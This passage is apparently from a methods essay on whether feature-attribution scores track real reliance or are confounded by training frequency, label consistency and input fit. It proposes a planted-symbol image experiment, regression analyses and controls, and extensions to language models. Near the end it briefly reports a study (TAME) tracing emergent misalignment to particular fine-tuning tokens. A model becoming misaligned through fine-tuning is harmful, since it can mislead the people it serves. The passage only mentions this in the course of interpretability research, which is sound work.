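| Two objects per class (Zhang and colleagues) | Which object the network used | Frequency and consistency | Accuracy with one object removed | None, but no attribution scores |
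| Reassigned bird labels (Zhou and colleagues) | How well the bird predicts the label | Artifact's frequency and consistency | Accuracy that requires the artifact | Fit |
| Digit and square (Shah and colleagues) | Position of the square | Its frequency and consistency | Predictions after blanking the square | Fit |
| Hospital tags (Adebayo and colleagues) | Whether training images had the tag | Test images | Share of images that change class when the tag is added | All three |
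| Rare and common tokens (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Token frequency | Task and token length | Patching of connections | Fit |
| Sorting and reversing lists (Ye) | Task | Model design | Ablation | All three |
| Wrong labels (Maini and colleagues) | Labels of 10% of images | Images | Resetting and retraining single layers | Consistency and fit, which change together |
| Answer formats (Kim and colleagues) | Task and format, separately | Questions | None | Earlier frequency of each format; fit |
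| Removed properties (Sindlinger and colleagues) | Presence of a property in the training text | Model design | Retraining without the property | Consistency and fit |

Of the experiments in the table, only the test with two objects per class controlled for input fit, and it produced no scores. Only the study of rare and common tokens varied training frequency by itself over several levels.

### A grid of planted symbols

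This proposed design combines published methods. An experimenter takes 10,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, adds a small symbol to 1%, 5% or 20% of them, and trains image classifiers on the result. Of the photographs with the symbol, 50%, 75% or 95% show dogs. Combining these percentages gives nine versions of the training data. The table shows how many dog and cat photographs have the symbol in each version.

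| Frequency | Consistency 50% | Consistency 75% | Consistency 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 dogs, 50 cats | 75 dogs, 25 cats | 95 dogs, 5 cats |
| 5% | 250 dogs, 250 cats | 375 dogs, 125 cats | 475 dogs, 25 cats |
| 20% | 1,000 dogs, 1,000 cats | 1,500 dogs, 500 cats | 1,900 dogs, 100 cats |

The absence of the symbol can also become a clue. In the last version, 61% of the unmarked photographs show cats. Adding a second symbol to an equal number of other photographs prevents this, provided it appears with cats as consistently as the first appears with dogs. The unmarked photographs are then half dogs and half cats in every version.

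Each version needs several networks, say five, for a total of 45. Each network gets its own random start and its own random choice of photographs to mark. One network per version would not be enough, because networks that make the same predictions can have different attributions, as *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) measures the stability of the scores as the share of top-ranked positions that two training runs have in common. The baseline is the overlap between shuffled scores, which is about a tenth if each run selects its top 10% of positions. Low agreement may mean that the runs rely on different features, so reliance has to be measured separately for every network.

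Some test photographs should fit their labels well, some moderately and others badly. The experimenter can measure fit using label residuals from reference networks trained without symbols, and choose groups of photographs with residuals of about 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9. Residuals from the networks under study would be a worse choice. A network that treats the symbol as a sign of a dog gives marked dogs smaller residuals, so the measure of fit would depend partly on frequency and consistency. Each group should include both typical and unusual dogs, since photographs with the same residual can differ in how typical they are of their class. For loss gradients, the experimenter can also score the same photograph with the label "dog" and with the label "cat", which changes the residual but not the network or the image.

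Every test photograph exists with and without the symbol, so the experimenter can measure reliance on each one directly:

$$R = f(x_{\text{marked}}) - f(x_{\text{unmarked}})$$

Here $f$ is the log-odds of "dog", which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit.

Using the original photograph avoids choosing a replacement arbitrarily. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of scoring words in a sentiment classifier and could make any of them score highest by changing how the test altered the text. On one measure, the method that deletes words scored 0.541 when the test also deleted words, while the other two scored 0.477 and 0.466. When the test replaced words with plausible alternatives, a method based on such replacements scored highest.

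Besides restoring the original, the experimenter could swap the symbol for an unfamiliar one of the same size and contrast. This would measure how much more the network responds to this symbol than to any similar mark.

### Two decisive comparisons

The clearest evidence of a confound would come from cells of the grid where a factor changes but reliance does not, as in the earlier example of two spam filters that rely equally on "prize" but have different scores for it. Reliance may not be equal by default, because frequency often raises it. The experimenter could use pilot runs to find training settings, such as the amount of dropout or the number of steps, that equalize average reliance across the cells. They would then train new networks with those settings and keep them all, since keeping only the networks that match would select partly on chance. The settings could also affect the scores,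 so the experimenter should vary them within a single cell as well.

The other comparison needs a network that uses only one of two symbols with equal frequency and consistency. The two always appear together in training, like the objects in the two-object test. Fit is equal too, because both are in the same photograph. Different networks may come to rely mostly on different symbols. The test set should also include photographs with each symbol alone, because removing one may have no effect while the other is present.

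An experimenter should use half of the test photographs to pick the networks that use the two symbols most unequally, and the other half to compare scores. Otherwise chance variation would exaggerate the difference. If every network uses both symbols, training two kinds of model on the same data may help, since BERT and RoBERTa differed in their use of three patterns in the same sentence pairs.

The numbers below are invented. Each one is the value on the second side of the comparison when the value on the first side is 1. The last column describes a score that follows the factor named in its row or, for the equal pair, any of the three factors.

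| Comparison | Reliance | Score that follows reliance | Score that follows the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 5% and 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Consistency 75% and 95% | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Residual 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Equal pair, unequal use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first three rows can reveal a confound, but a score that does not depend on the network would pass them too. An edge filter, for example, would give the same value on both sides of every comparison, so it would fail only in the last row. The experiment therefore needs both kinds of comparison.

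### Regression and the risk of adjusting for reliance

Real scores may depend on reliance and on several other factors at once. A regression over all networks $j$ and test photographs $i$ can estimate each contribution:

$$S_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_R R_{ij} + \beta_F \log f_j + \beta_C q_j + \beta_I r_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$S$ is the symbol's score, $f$ its frequency, $q$ its consistency and $r$ the photograph's label residual. The term $u_j$ allows for differences between networks that affect all of a network's scores. If the score depends only on reliance, $\beta_F$, $\beta_C$ and $\beta_I$ are zero.

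Training frequency and label consistency vary only between networks, so the sample size for studying their effects is 45 networks, no matter how many photographs the experimenter scores. An analysis of loss gradients also needs an $R \times r$ term, because the residual multiplies the slope instead of adding to it.

Frequency can raise the score by raising reliance ($R$), as it should, or it can raise the score directly, which is the confound. Reliance is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some of its effect. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that adjusting for a mediator blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. Including $R$ in the regression is therefore appropriate for estimating frequency's direct effect, but it would bias an estimate of the total effect, which requires a regression without $R$.

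Their guide also describes collider bias, which is more troublesome here. If some unmeasured variable affects both reliance and the score, adjusting for reliance can create an association between frequency and the score even when frequency has no direct effect on the score. Assigning frequency at random doesn't prevent this, as *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains for clinical trials, because the experimenter has not assigned reliance at random.

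For example, suppose some networks happen to respond more steeply than others, by an amount $U$ that is unrelated to frequency $F$. Steepness increases reliance and also makes the score overstate it:

$$R = F + U, \qquad S = R + U$$

Frequency affects the score only through reliance, but the regression gives frequency a coefficient of $-1$ because $U = R - F$ and so $S = 2R - F$. For two networks to have equal reliance, the one trained with the rarer symbol must be steeper, and steeper networks have inflated scores.

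Errors in measuring reliance cause a different mistake. For one network, one photograph and one kind of removal, $R$ is exact. It becomes an estimate when it stands for something broader, such as reliance under other kinds of removal. Suppose the score equals true reliance, which is $aF + V$, where $V$ varies for reasons unrelated to frequency. If the measured value also contains a random error $e$, the regression gives frequency a coefficient of

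$$a(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, frequency appears to have a direct effect of 0.1 when it has none. If $F$ and $V$ both have a variance of 1, the standard error is about 0.05 with 100 independent observations and 0.005 with 10,000, so collecting more data makes the false result look more certain.

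Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false-positive rates in analyses of this kind can approach 100%, and are highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures. In genetics, Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, simulated data in which the mediator carried the whole effect but every variable was measured with error. With samples of 200, their method correctly identified full mediation in 41% of cases and wrongly inferred an additional direct effect in 39%. This error became more common in larger samples.

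Subtraction can avoid both problems for scores that estimate the effect of removal in the same units as $R$, such as gradient times input or integrated gradients. The experimenter calculates $D = S - R$ for every photograph and tests whether $D$ varies with frequency, consistency or fit. In the first example $D$ is $U$, and in the second it is $-e$. Neither is related to frequency, so the false effects disappear.

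This works only if the score should equal reliance. If a method's score is always twice the reliance, then $D = R$, and frequency will seem to matter because it affects $R$. Comparing the logarithms of $S$ and $R$ would correct for a constant multiple, but logarithms are undefined when reliance is zero or negative. A score that underestimates reliance only when reliance is large would also make $D$ vary with frequency, so we still need the comparison at equal reliance.

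An experimenter could also try to set reliance directly, such as by fading the symbol in the inputs to networks that respond to it strongly. In causal inference, the effect of frequency that remains when reliance is held fixed is called a controlled direct effect. However, fading the symbol would also make it less salient.

### Controls

The experimenter should first compute the scores for the log-odds, a single logit, the probability and the loss, and compare each with the effect of removal on the same output. A factor that matters for the loss but not for the log-odds probably works through the label residual.

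*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for attention heads. It correlates gradients under several losses with the change in accuracy when a head puts 99% of its attention on a relevant word. A rise in accuracy is easy to interpret, but a fall may occur because the head attends less to another important word. Planting a symbol creates the same problem if the symbol covers part of the animal, so the symbol belongs in the background.

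An untrained network shows what score the symbol receives before any learning. Because it may also respond to the symbol, comparing both the symbol's average score and its measured effect in the trained and untrained networks is useful. Similarity between the two networks' maps is less informative. In tests on time series, *Time to Focus* (2022) found that randomizing a single layer made the maps unrelated to the originals for every method. Networks trained on unmarked photographs provide another comparison, because they have learned about cats and dogs but not about the symbol.

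Two baselines for images, an edge filter and raw pixel values, need no network. The edge filter shows how much of a result salience alone could produce. In their watermark study, Clark and colleagues found that the presence of a watermark explained 39% of the variation in importance for an edge filter and 51% for raw pixel values, close to the 45% to 67% for attribution methods. The edge filter's output also differed slightly between cats and dogs, so experimenters should randomly select which photographs to watermark within each class and analyze each class separately.

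The other baseline counts how often each feature occurs with each label. Sahoo and Mishra used it for graph networks and argue that gradients do better when features interact in more complex ways. The comparison of paired symbols directly tests for information that a count can't contain.

Dividing the symbol's score by the length (norm) of the whole input gradient shows how much the symbol stands out within its photograph. This may remove real differences in sensitivity, so the experimenter should report both the original and the divided scores. In text, each token's gradient is a list of numbers that has to be reduced to one score. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) used remove-and-retrain tests to select a reduction. For this experiment, removal without retraining is a better criterion because it measures the original network.

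Salience is constant across the grid if all networks receive the same test photographs with the same symbol. It is harder to hold constant when comparing two symbols within one network. The experimenter can use mirror images of one shape, which have equal contrast and edge length, and swap their positions between training runs.

### What is feasible for large language models

An experimenter can run the tests on any trained language model with public weights by removing a phrase from a prompt, grouping prompts by fit and computing gradients for several outputs. If a model is available only through a text interface, the experimenter can still remove phrases but can't compute gradients. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information at a time and samples several new answers without it. This method counts information as having no influence if the model would have given the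 same answer without it, even if the information supports that answer. The log-odds of the answer could still reflect that support, so they are a better measure where available.

Training 45 large models from scratch would be too expensive for most researchers. Fine-tuning an existing model on invented facts is cheaper, and Yu and colleagues have built a generator for such data. They control how many documents contain each fact and fine-tune a separate model for each random seed. They can also add more facts without changing the number of documents per fact. This lowers each fact's share of the training data but not its count, which would help show whether scores follow relative or absolute frequency. They can optionally include distractor documents, which have the same format as the test questions but contain irrelevant information.

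This generator would need an addition to vary consistency. For example, if 15 of the 20 documents about an invented company place it in one city and five place it in another, the consistency is 75%. Even with this addition, the results might not apply to pretraining, because fine-tuning makes smaller changes to a model that has already learned a great deal.

Small models trained from scratch would help fill that gap. The experimenter should vary regularization, among other settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that weight decay, which shrinks parameters throughout training, affects rare tokens disproportionately and that this effect doesn't show up in the overall loss. The one-word spam filter likewise relied less on rare words when training penalized large weights.

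Researchers know training frequency only partly, at best, for existing large models. Many developers don't release their training text. When the text is public, researchers can count tokens, but counts of exact phrases miss paraphrases. Adjusting for an inaccurate count removes only part of frequency's effect, which is the same problem that an inaccurate measure of reliance creates.

Naturally rare and common words also differ in more than frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests language models on grammatical sentence pairs with words of different frequencies. The sentences with the rarest words contain more tokens, although they have about as many words as the others. Accuracy still declined for the rarest words after matching on token count, but the matching discarded many items, and *FreqBLiMP* treats it as a robustness check, not a controlled estimate. In one test of subject–verb agreement,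 a distracting noun lowered accuracy by 24.3 percentage points with the most common words and 17.1 with the rarest, perhaps because common words have misleading associations. Invented names with equal token counts would avoid some of these differences.

Without reliable counts, researchers can at least control for surprisal, the negative log of the probability a model gives a token. *TAME* (2026) studies which tokens in medical fine-tuning data cause emergent misalignment. Its attribution scores correlate at 0.68 with the base model's surprisal. Tokens that express unwarranted certainty received more than their share of the scores, so the paper tested whether this was only because they were less predictable. It divided all tokens into five groups by surprisal. For Llama, tokens expressing unwarranted certainty were overrepresented in every group, by factors of 1.03 to 2.18.

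Surprisal measures input fit, however, and controls for frequency only indirectly. For example, "Francisco" is fairly rare but easy to predict after "San". To separate frequency from input fit, a researcher could select common and rare tokens with equal surprisal and compare each group's attribution scores with the effect of excluding that group from fine-tuning.
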